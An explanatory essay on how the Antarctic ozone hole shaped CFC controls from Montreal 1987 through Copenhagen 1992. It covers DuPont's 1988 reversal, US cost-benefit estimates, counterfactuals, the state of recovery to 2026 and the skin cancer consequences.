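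The charge about money is harder to assess. NASA benefited from public concern about ozone, and this may have influenced how and when it announced the results. It does not affect the accuracy of the ClO measurements, which Bailey did not dispute.

Bailey also argued that even a real northern hole would do little harm, since it would come in February or early March, when the sun is low and people are mostly indoors. That is a fair point about the hole, but it doesn't apply to the summer losses, which he also doubted. He cited Belgian meteorologists who thought that falling air pollution had distorted the readings from ground instruments and created a false downward trend of 1.69 per cent per decade. Subtracting this would still leave a northern summer loss of about 1.6 per cent per decade, and pollution could hardly explain losses at 45 degrees south, where there is little industry.

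Bailey meant to reassure readers when he wrote that losing 5 per cent of the ozone would increase a person's exposure to ultraviolet light about as much as moving 60 miles south. But UNEP's skin cancer estimate implies that a sustained loss of this size would cause about 12 per cent more cases. Both claims can be true, because a risk too small to influence where one person lives can still cause many extra cancers in a large population.

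NASA had said that a hole might form if the cold lasted. The cold did not last, so the hole's absence does not make the warning false. A forecaster who gives a one-in-five chance of a storm should expect no storm four times out of five. Equally, one winter can't show that the warning was a good one, and because NASA said only "might" and gave no odds, it is hard to hold the agency to its forecast.

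The measurement and the conditional warning were sound, but NASA overstated them. Watson had told governments in 1989 that the Arctic vortex usually breaks up in time, so NASA's scientists had every reason to think that no hole was the most likely outcome. People who heard about 30 per cent losses over Boston would probably not have understood that. The press then made things worse by dropping the condition. *Time*'s cover story of 17 February declared that "the threat is here and now" and, according to Delaney (2023), in *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*, warned that holes would be opening up over countries from Russia to Canada.

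Ending production in 1995 could only reduce the risk of an ozone hole in later winters, so the case for it did not depend on whether the vortex held in spring 1992. On the London schedule, chlorine would keep rising for most of the decade. ClO had reached 1.5 ppb over the north, and only the weather had kept it from doing much more damage.

Later measurements support parts of both positions. NOAA reports that ozone fell to record lows in many places in 1992 and 1993, partly because of the Pinatubo eruption, with spring losses above 20 per cent in some populated northern regions. These were not far short of the 30 per cent that NASA had described as possible. But the longer-term projections were too pessimistic. According to NOAA, by 1994 to 1997 northern middle latitudes had lost 5.4 per cent of their ozone in winter and spring since 1979, and 2.8 per cent in summer and autumn. Extending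 the earlier trend in a straight line had given 7.6 and 3.4 per cent, and the 1991 panels had expected even larger losses by 2000.

The episode did no visible harm to the policy. Governments accepted the scientists' advice again in Copenhagen, nine months after the hole failed to appear. The episode did give critics, who were a minority, an example to use. Some of them went on arguing that the chlorine in the stratosphere came from volcanoes and sea spray. In December 1994 NASA announced that a satellite had detected stratospheric fluorine gases, which have no natural source. Mark Schoeberl, who had once suspected that winds caused the ozone hole, told reporters that this ruled out natural chlorine as the cause, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

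The disagreement over policy was also narrower than Bailey's tone suggests. He accepted that CFCs contributed to the Antarctic hole, thought it made sense to phase them out and approved of the London agreement. He objected to bringing the phase-out forward by four years.

### What the parties agreed in Copenhagen

The parties met from 23 to 25 November 1992. The table compares their decisions with the two earlier agreements. All dates are for industrialised countries, and the London and Copenhagen limits apply from 1 January of the year shown.

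| Chemical | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% cut from mid-1998 (five CFCs only) | phase-out 2000 | 75% cut 1994, phase-out 1996 |
| Halons | freeze from 1992 | phase-out 2000, except essential uses | phase-out 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | not covered | phase-out 2000 | 85% cut 1995, phase-out 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | not covered | phase-out 2005 | 50% cut 1994, phase-out 1996 |
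| HCFCs | not covered | reporting only | cap 1996, phase-out 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | not covered | not covered | freeze 1995 at 1991 level |

The Copenhagen figures come from an archived government paper, *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*, and the IEA's *Montreal Protocol* gives the same phase-out dates. The parties also banned HBFCs, gases related to HCFCs but containing bromine, from 1996.

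The interim cuts were as important as the new end dates. From 1991, Copenhagen allowed industrialised countries three years of CFC production at the full 1986 level, then two at a quarter of that level. The total was 3.5 times their 1986 output, compared with about 5.5 times under the London schedule. The actual reduction was probably smaller, since companies were already producing well below the limit.

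The changes to the controls on CFCs, halons and the two solvents were adjustments, which needed no ratification and took effect in 1993. The controls on HCFCs, HBFCs and methyl bromide needed an amendment, which took effect in 1994, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

The faster dates did not yet apply to developing countries. UNEP's *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)* shows that the parties left that decision to a later review. The delay weakens one of Bailey's better objections, that costlier substitutes would slow the spread of refrigeration in poor countries.

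The limit on HCFCs was looser than it looks. From 1996 each industrialised country could use, in a year,

cap = HCFC use in 1989 + 3.1% of CFC use in 1989

The treaty counts each gas by weight multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common coolant, has a potential of 0.055. Suppose a country used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, all with a potential of 1. The second part of the formula allows it 3,100 weighted tonnes, or about 56,000 actual tonnes of HCFC-22 (3,100/0.055), enough to replace more than half of its CFCs tonne for tonne. The cap then fell to 65 per cent of its starting level in 2004, 35 per cent in 2010, 10 per cent in 2015 and 0.5 per cent in 2020, and is due to reach zero in 2030.

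### New evidence or better substitutes

Substitutes probably explain most of the four years by which the CFC phase-out was brought forward. The parties were already asking about a 1997 phase-out before they had heard about the summer ozone losses or the Arctic, and the technical panel told them it was feasible. The summer losses gave them a stronger reason to adopt it. The final date, 1 January 1996, was the one Bush had announced in February, so alarm about the Arctic may explain the last of the four years.

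The phase-out date for methyl chloroform moved furthest, from 2005 to 1996, and substitutes mattered even more in this case. Governments had known in London that the solvent contributed a lot of chlorine, but many had doubted that industry could do without it so soon. The main change after that was in the technical advice. Putting methyl chloroform on the accelerated CFC schedule would also lower the chlorine peak by about 0.1 ppb, more than half the reduction from ending CFCs and carbon tetrachloride three years early.

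The parties set a 1994 phase-out date for halons because users had found that they could avoid many releases, and because a new method of calculation had raised the estimated ozone-depleting potential of halon-1301 from 10 to about 16, although the new figure was uncertain.

HCFCs were substitutes for CFCs, so ending them immediately would have made it harder to end CFCs. The science panel had calculated that even strict controls on HCFC-22 would lower the chlorine peak by no more than 0.03 ppb, although they would speed up the later decline. This made it reasonable to give industry until 2030.

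Methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil and crops, is the clearest case of a control that followed from new evidence. It was the largest source of bromine in the stratosphere. The science panel estimated that reducing it by a tenth would help the ozone layer as much as reducing chlorine by 0.045 to 0.18 ppb. The upper end of that range matched the gain from ending CFCs three years early. But nobody knew how much of the gas came from human activity, and *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Andersen and Sarma, 2002) also records opposition to controls. The parties agreed only to freeze its use, and exempted the fumigation of goods for quarantine and before shipment.

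## How much of the phase-out the hole explains

In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production, in 1990 they agreed to end it, and in 1992 they agreed to end it four years sooner. The ozone hole was only one of the reasons. Chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes, the United States expected to gain far more than it paid, a network of scientists and officials pressed for controls, and the treaty penalised countries that stayed out. Company profits are probably the most popular alternative explanation, and they are the easiest to test because DuPont, the largest producer, left a record with dates.

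### DuPont's promise and its reversal

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. On 30 June 1975 it said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it would stop making any fluorocarbon if "reputable evidence" showed that the chemical endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace (1997), a campaign group hostile to the company, reproduces the wording.

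DuPont also looked for replacements, spending about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its chemists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which drew partly on help from DuPont officials, reports that the company stopped funding this research in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

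By then CFCs had become a poor business in the United States. The collapse of the spray-can market had left factories with too much capacity, and for more than a decade prices had risen no faster than inflation.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard ozone models again. World CFC production was growing because air conditioning, refrigeration and foams had more than replaced the lost spray-can sales. With that growth, almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. In September DuPont called for an international limit on CFC production. It wanted to hold output near its existing level and preferred to take 20 to 30 years to move to substitutes.

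On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, but gave no date (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

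The panel's report explains the reversal far better than anything else that happened in those twenty days. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March, but DuPont already supported the treaty. The senators' letter had embarrassed the company, but DuPont had still refused after receiving it.

DuPont seems to have acted mainly on the panel's findings about ozone loss in the north. Its officials pointed to losses of up to 3 per cent over populated parts of the United States and Europe. The first aircraft results from Antarctica, published at the end of September 1987, were strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole, but DuPont held its position for more than five months afterwards. The evidence probably made the northern losses much harder to dismiss, though, since nobody could still claim that chlorine destroyed ozone only in theory.

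### Whether the substitutes came first

According to a common account, DuPont came to support CFC controls because it had profitable substitutes before the Montreal Protocol. European officials suspected this at the time. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says DuPont was the first company to offer an alternative to CFCs, and that industry became able to supply alternatives in 1986.

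The dates do not support this. DuPont restarted its research only in 1986. The producers set up joint programmes to test substitutes for toxicity in late 1987 and early 1988, after governments had adopted the treaty. DuPont raised its spending to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. When DuPont announced the phase-out, Steed said it would take about five years to finish toxicity tests and build factories for the refrigeration substitutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

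The main candidate for refrigeration was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce it commercially before 1993, and it was 1989 before DuPont moved its own date up to the end of 1990. By March 1988 DuPont was selling substitutes for some easier uses, such as foam food packaging. In April the makers of foam containers pledged to convert by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

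A weaker version of the claim still holds. DuPont knew by 1986 which chemicals were promising, and it had good reason to think it could develop them faster than its rivals. According to a timeline published by NJIT, a university in New Jersey, producers suggested in June 1986 that safe substitutes might be possible if the price was high enough. They expected that to be five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Almost nobody would pay that much unless governments restricted CFCs, so the profits depended on regulation.

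This limits what the profit motive can explain, because DuPont first needed a reason to expect regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group became convinced in 1986 that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted. The EPA was saying publicly that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and the hole had revived public interest. Some of industry's influence on the treaty was therefore an indirect effect of the hole.

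### Who profited from the rules

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that regulation suited the largest producers. CFCs were cheap bulk chemicals with thin margins. The substitutes required difficult engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies could afford. If a substitute sold for five times the price of CFCs, a company could sell a fifth of the volume and take in the same revenue.

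Customers would hardly notice the increase. If the coolant accounts for $2 of the cost of a $600 refrigerator, a coolant ten times as expensive would add $18, or 3 per cent, to the refrigerator's cost. Greenpeace quotes Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC division, as saying that with most of a $3 billion market about to be regulated out of existence, there was "tremendous market potential".

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect on the company in the week of the decision. That may be true, but DuPont had worked out the commercial case two years earlier. Its managers also knew that the panel's report would speed up regulation, and the head of external affairs wanted DuPont to get credit for moving first.

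A Harvard Business School case study described March 1988 as a "very sharp" turning point for DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe argue instead that the announcement only accelerated a change the company had begun in 1986. But if management had already decided to leave the CFC business soon, it is hard to see why Heckert refused the senators on 4 March and damaged the company's reputation. McFarland was the only industry member of the Trends Panel, so someone at DuPont presumably knew roughly what it would report, but he did not recommend ending production until after the report came out. DuPont most likely chose its direction in 1986 and then moved much faster because of the panel's findings.

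The behavior of the companies that used CFCs is a stronger objection to the profit explanation. Electronics firms were expected to be the hardest to convert because nobody had found a good replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards. Yet as they changed or dropped the cleaning step, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. European spray-can makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the HCFCs the chemical companies were offering. Congress then taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs.

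DuPont may still have expected to profit, but this evidence shows that the big producers had much less control over the transition than the argument about their profits suggests. When Tom Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that ozone was an "exceptionally easy problem", with few producers and simple substitutes. Replacing CFC-113 turned out to be easy, but in 1988 the chemical and electronics industries both expected it to be among the hardest parts of the phase-out.

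Falkner, who gives companies more credit than most writers do, argues that their decisions did more than science or politics to move governments from a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out. The Trends Panel did not recommend any particular policy, and most industries that used CFCs went on defending the Montreal limits. DuPont could have done the same, but it moved before its own regulator did. In September 1988, six months after DuPont's announcement, Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, first said that countries must go beyond Montreal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

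Falkner makes a similar argument about Germany. In December 1988 Hoechst, the country's largest CFC producer, said it would support an eventual phase-out. CFCs made up only about 0.5 per cent of its sales, so it had little to lose. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early end to CFCs.

This is good evidence that companies made the phase-out look achievable. But DuPont acted nine days after the Trends Panel reported, and Hoechst acted after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut. Both companies were responding to scientific or political pressure, even if they could have responded differently.

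Evidence and profit became harder to separate as motives as the substitutes came closer to market. In January 1990 DuPont testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 the company brought its own date for ending CFCs forward to 1996, citing the new assessment of ozone loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By then DuPont also had new products to sell, and an earlier ban would have helped it sell them.

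### What the United States expected to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States backed the treaty because it was an extraordinarily good deal for Americans. His EPA estimates come from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All parties follow the Montreal Protocol |
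|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most environmental treaties are hard to negotiate because each country would rather let the others pay, but on these figures the United States would have gained even if nobody else had acted. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Estimates that far ahead are very uncertain, but the costs of acting alone would have exceeded the benefits only if the EPA had overstated those benefits about 65-fold.

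The estimates also show why the United States still wanted a treaty. Acting alone would mainly have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions would still have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100. Getting every country to take part was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States at no extra cost.

The hole played little part in this reasoning. Hoffman and Wells note in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that neither the negotiators nor the EPA, when it wrote its domestic rules, took account of early signs that ozone was already thinning worldwide. The forecasts depended much more on how fast CFC emissions would grow. Peter Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the projected health effects were 90 per cent greater with growth of 2.5 per cent a year than with growth of 1.2 per cent. After fifty years, emissions would be 3.4 times their starting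 level at the faster rate and 1.8 times at the slower one.

Emissions of ozone-depleting gases were stable from 1975 to 1984 and then rose quickly until 1987, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025). The rise began just as the hole became public, so historians can easily credit the hole with a change of mind that the production figures would have caused anyway. DuPont's 1986 review is an example, since it relied on ordinary models that could not reproduce the hole.

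National interest explains Europe's position less convincingly. Europeans were also vulnerable to skin cancer, and a similar calculation would almost certainly have favoured controls there. Yet the European Community resisted anything beyond a modest cut. Sunstein suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits, and describes how closely the British government listened to ICI, the country's main CFC producer. But if governments were protecting a few exporters, their policy did not follow from costs and benefits to the whole country. When Sunstein published a version of the article in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that cost-benefit analysis was not a reliable method.

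The EPA's figures also can't explain why governments went beyond 50 per cent. The agency expected the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone loss to 1.2 per cent by 2100, which left little more to gain from ending CFCs. But in March 1988 DuPont calculated that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if the Montreal cuts took full effect in five years instead of ten. The treaty's terms had not changed in its first six months, but in that time the panel's evidence of actual ozone losses had made them look inadequate.

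### Experts and trade penalties

Haas credits the network of scientists and officials with much of the timing and strength of the controls. He interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP is based. In his account, the network mattered mainly because it influenced the American government and DuPont, whose decisions then changed everyone else's options.

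DuPont's record fits this well. Its 1986 review used models and assumptions similar to those in an international assessment of the previous year, and McFarland could take the Trends Panel's findings straight to his managers. Without people like him, the company might have spent months disputing the report. But scientists had been warning about CFCs since 1974, and between 1980 and 1985 they had achieved very little. In 1982 members of the American delegation even said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans. The network helps to explain how quickly governments and companies acted on new evidence, but it had little effect without that evidence.

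The trade penalties explain why so few countries tried to profit by staying out of the treaty. Reinstein, the American negotiator, used refrigerators as his example. The early substitutes for CFCs cost more and worked slightly less well, so a refrigerator needed thicker insulation. Without the penalties, a manufacturer in a country outside the treaty could have kept using CFCs and sold cheaper refrigerators to Americans. DuPont similarly warned that producers would move to countries that had not signed.

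Reinstein told ADST that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because everyone eventually joined. That is consistent with the threat having worked, although India and China also wanted money before they would join. The restrictions made deep cuts safer for countries that already wanted them, because their companies were less likely to lose business to competitors in countries that had not joined. The restrictions did not give any government a reason to want less CFC in the air.

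### If there had been no hole

The British Antarctic Survey had considered ending the measurements at Halley Bay, so Farman's team could easily never have published. That would probably have made little difference. Andersen and colleagues note that Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low ozone over Japan's Syowa station in 1984, and NASA was already checking its satellite readings. Someone else would probably have announced the hole within a year or two, although perhaps too late to affect the Montreal talks.

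It is harder to say what would have happened if the Antarctic stratosphere had been slightly warmer and no hole had formed. Governments would still have had the Vienna mandate and the 1987 target date, CFC production would have been growing, and the EPA's estimates would have supported controls. DuPont might have waited longer to support a limit, since its managers were also responding to public concern. A treaty in 1987 or soon after still seems likely, perhaps with a freeze and a smaller cut.

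The larger difference would have come in 1988. NASA set up the Trends Panel to settle a dispute about worldwide satellite readings, so the panel would probably have existed without the hole. It would still have found that northern ozone had thinned by a few per cent, but the evidence that CFCs were responsible would have been much weaker, and Heckert could have repeated his answer of 4 March and sounded reasonable. Chemists would also have had less reason to study reactions on cold particles, which later helped to explain losses outside Antarctica.

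Without the hole, governments would probably have waited for the 1991 assessment, which found losses in spring and summer in both hemispheres, before agreeing to end CFCs. If so, the hole brought the decision forward by two to four years. UNEP's advisers had calculated that each year of delay in ending emissions would postpone recovery by three to four years. If production had also ended two to four years later, the ozone layer would have taken roughly 6 to 16 years longer to recover.

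This assumes that the treaty changed what countries did. Some economists doubt it, partly because many governments cut CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares emissions under the protocol with those predicted from countries' earlier behaviour, and concludes that the treaty reduced emissions. Andersen and colleagues' figures also suggest this, since emissions were rising quickly until governments signed. The early cuts are weak evidence that countries would have acted without the treaty, because companies could anticipate its limits.

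A hole that nobody could trace to CFCs would have contributed much less to the phase-out than the real one. The public would have seen the same maps and been just as worried, and the 1987 treaty might have been identical, because delegates adopted it while the cause of the hole was still disputed. But companies could have gone on blaming winds or the sun. By 1990 governments would have had no chlorine level at which they could expect the hole to close, so they would have had a much weaker reason to reduce chlorine rather than just stop its rise.

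### Dividing the credit

The hole explains least about the terms of the 1987 treaty. American self-interest, growing production and DuPont's support for a limit would probably have produced some agreement without the hole. The trade penalties also helped to bring in countries that might have stayed out. The hole made the Montreal talks less likely to fail, and it may have made the cut in CFCs somewhat larger.

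The hole explains most about the decision to end CFCs. Once scientists had traced it to chlorine, the ozone losses that the Trends Panel reported in the north became credible evidence of the same danger over populated countries. DuPont changed its position within days of the panel's report, and by the spring of 1989 the United States and the European Community had both promised to end CFCs by 2000. DuPont and Hoechst also deserve some credit, because governments might not have promised a phase-out if the main producers had insisted it was impossible.

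By 1992 governments already intended to end CFCs, and they chose an earlier date mainly because substitutes had arrived sooner than expected and ozone was thinning in summer over populated areas. The Antarctic hole was no longer the main influence, but without it governments would probably have started the phase-out several years later.

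## How much damage was done before the warning worked

Antarctica was already losing a large share of its spring ozone when Farman's team published in 1985, so the hole was damage as well as a warning. The warning came too late to prevent severe loss over Antarctica, but early enough to prevent most of the loss that would otherwise have followed over populated areas.

### From the first losses to recovery

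The chlorine figures below are for air near the ground, which takes up to five years to reach the polar stratosphere.

| Date | Event | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Large spring ozone losses begin over Antarctica | 1.5 to 2 ppb |
| May 1985 | Farman's team reports the losses | about 3 ppb |
| By late 1991 | World CFC consumption is 40% below its 1986 level | about 3.4 ppb |
| 1992 to 1994 | Chlorine near the ground peaks | about 3.7 ppb |
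| 1996 | Industrialised countries end CFC production | – |
| Around 2000 | Ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica peak | – |
| 2010 | Legal CFC production ends worldwide | – |
| 2066 to the 2070s | Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | – |

NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* notes that the ozone hole stayed small before 1984 because there was still little chlorine and bromine over Antarctica. So the British team announced the hole only a year or two after it became large. But ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica kept rising for about 15 years after the announcement, and recovery will take at least 66 years from that peak.

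A simplified calculation shows how much of this was already unavoidable in May 1985. Suppose every emission had stopped that month, including leaks from existing refrigerators. Of the 3.0 ppb of chlorine in the air, natural sources supplied 0.6, CFC-12 0.75, and the two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, about 0.39 each. Treat the remaining 0.87 as CFC-11. With lifetimes of 102 years for CFC-12, 52 for CFC-11, about 30 for carbon tetrachloride and 5 for methyl chloroform, the chlorine left after t years is

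C(t) = 0.6 + 0.75e^(−t/102) + 0.87e^(−t/52) + 0.39e^(−t/30) + 0.39e^(−t/5)

The chlorine level falls to 2 ppb, at which UNEP's advisers expected the hole to close, after a little over 20 years. Even an impossibly fast response would therefore have left a hole over Antarctica until about 2006, and somewhat longer because the gases reach the stratosphere slowly.

Production in industrialised countries actually ended almost eleven years after the announcement. The scientists who advised the parties before Copenhagen expected chlorine to fall below 2 ppb in 2053 under a phase-out schedule close to the one adopted. The comparison is rough because they used slightly different lifetimes, but it suggests that eleven years of continued emissions will make the hole last four or five decades longer.

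The 1974 paper by Molina and Rowland was the only warning that came before the damage. If emissions had stopped then, chlorine would probably never have reached the level at which the hole opened. The spray-can bans that followed delayed the hole a little at most.

### The ozone layer today

The 2026 ozone hole was on average a third larger than the 2025 hole, almost entirely because of the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in three decades, averaging 18.71 million square kilometres from 7 September to 13 October, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The 2026 hole averaged 25 million over the same dates, making it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). Ozone-depleting gases hardly changed between the two seasons, but in August and September 2026 the atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were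 especially weak, and cold air covered a wider area.

Area is only one measure of an ozone hole. The lowest ozone over the South Pole in 2026 was 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size*, whose headline wrongly calls the hole's size a record. The ozone mass deficit, the total mass of ozone missing inside the hole, peaked at 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (World Meteorological Organization, 2026).

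A better measure of progress is Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. That would have raised its seasonal average to as much as 28.5 million, well above the record of 26.6 million set in 2006, and it would probably have been the largest ozone hole yet.

The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but that ranking overstates the recovery. It was only the 14th smallest since 1979, which means it was larger than nine of the thirteen holes between 1979 and 1991. It was still this large because chlorine levels remained high. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the air near the ground contained about 3.2 ppb of chlorine in 2020, slightly more than when Farman's team published.

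The weather can change the hole by a third from one year to the next, so scientists needed a better test of whether falling chlorine was responsible for the recovery. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues (2025) used climate models to work out how ozone should change in each month and at each height if ozone-depleting gases declined. Natural swings in the weather produce different patterns. The team compared these patterns with satellite measurements since 2005 and found the one expected from declining gases, with 95 per cent confidence that it was not chance. Scientists had used the same kind of reasoning in 1987 to rule out rival theories of the hole.

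The evidence of recovery is weaker outside the Antarctic. NOAA's summary of the 2022 assessment reports only limited signs there so far, with low confidence. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level in about 2040 for the near-global average and in 2045 for the Arctic. The weather can hide a small trend in these regions too. In 2025, ozone over much of the northern hemisphere was up to 30 Dobson units below its 1998–2008 average, which Steinbrecht (2026) attributes to weak atmospheric waves the previous winter.

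The expected date of Antarctic recovery may also be moving later. The 2022 assessment gave about 2066, while in November 2026 The Pulse of NH reported that researchers expected recovery by the 2070s. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Newman had already given Alabama Public Radio (2022) a range of "2060s to 2070s". The World Meteorological Organization says the executive summary of a new assessment has since come out and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

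The treaty exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that the leaks are helping to delay the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's figures that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. These figures imply that emissions are roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed steady and the assumed leak rate had been right. If this continues, the researchers expect it to delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

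### The world without controls

To estimate what the treaty prevented, modellers simulate an atmosphere in which nobody regulated CFCs. The best-known simulation is by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of ozone-depleting gases would grow by 3 per cent a year. That rate was modest by past standards, but it would multiply annual production by ten between 1987 and 2065.

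In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar holes stopped closing in summer. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

In the simulation, ozone lasted longest in the tropical lower stratosphere, where it stayed roughly constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Losses elsewhere had changed the circulation so that air rose faster over the tropics. Rising air expands and cools, and eventually the tropical stratosphere became cold enough for ozone-destroying reactions on particles, which had previously needed a polar winter. Someone monitoring only tropical ozone would have had about five years between the first clear sign and near-total loss.

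The 67 per cent figure exaggerates what the 1987 treaty achieved, however, because it assumes that governments would otherwise have done nothing for 80 years as ozone disappeared. They would almost certainly have acted at some point, so the practical alternative to the Montreal Protocol was a later treaty.

Simulations that stop earlier avoid much of this problem. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues simulated a world without CFC controls only up to 2013, using the weather that actually occurred. In the simulation, the Antarctic hole was 40 per cent larger by then, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes had reached about 15 per cent, more than twice the real figure. In the unusually cold spring of 2011, a deep hole opened over the Arctic, with less than 120 Dobson units of ozone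 in places. The Arctic hole that NASA warned of in February 1992 would therefore have appeared about two decades late, near populated countries.

### Skin cancers prevented and skin cancers on the way

IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an institute that campaigns for climate action, credits the recovery with avoiding hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone. This is consistent with academic estimates. *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States through Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Sasha Madronich and colleagues, 2021) puts the total avoided at about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts. These are lifetime totals for everyone born in the country between 1890 and 2100, so most of the cases would have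 come in the future. Like the ozone simulations, the estimate compares the treaty with no controls. It also assumes that people would have spent as much time in the sun under a much thinner ozone layer, which seems unlikely.

Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) compared the successive agreements instead, in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*. They calculated skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe:

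| Policy | Effect on skin cancer rates |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | about four times as high by 2100, still rising |
| Montreal cuts of 1987 | about twice as high by 2100, still rising |
| Copenhagen phase-out of 1992 | almost 10% higher at the peak, around 2060 |

In this calculation, most of the benefit came from agreements made after 1987. The Montreal cuts alone would have allowed rates to double. The later agreements, which depended much more on the Antarctic evidence, made the increase temporary rather than endless.

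The last row is also a rough estimate of the harm the world did not avoid. The peak comes about 60 years after the ozone minimum because skin cancer develops from decades of exposure. Someone who was a child in the 1990s received extra ultraviolet light when the ozone layer was thinnest, but may not develop a tumour until old age. If the calculation is right, most of the harm to people from past emissions has yet to appear, and further cuts in CFCs cannot undo past exposure. The increase will be very hard to detect because changes in sunbathing and screening can easily change skin cancer rates by more than 10 per cent.

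### A severe loss in an empty place

Almost nobody lived under the worst of the hole. Antarctica has no permanent population, and even in summer its research stations hold only a few thousand people. The edge of the hole sometimes passes over southern Chile and Argentina, but those regions are thinly populated. If October ozone had halved over France in the early 1980s, it would have been a public health emergency.

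The hole formed over a nearly uninhabited continent partly because it needs the cold and isolation of a polar winter, and places under such air tend to be harsh on the ground too. The greater luck was that the northern hemisphere, where most people live, has mountains and continents that disturb the polar vortex. A smoother northern hemisphere might have had its own hole in the 1980s, over a ring of inhabited countries.

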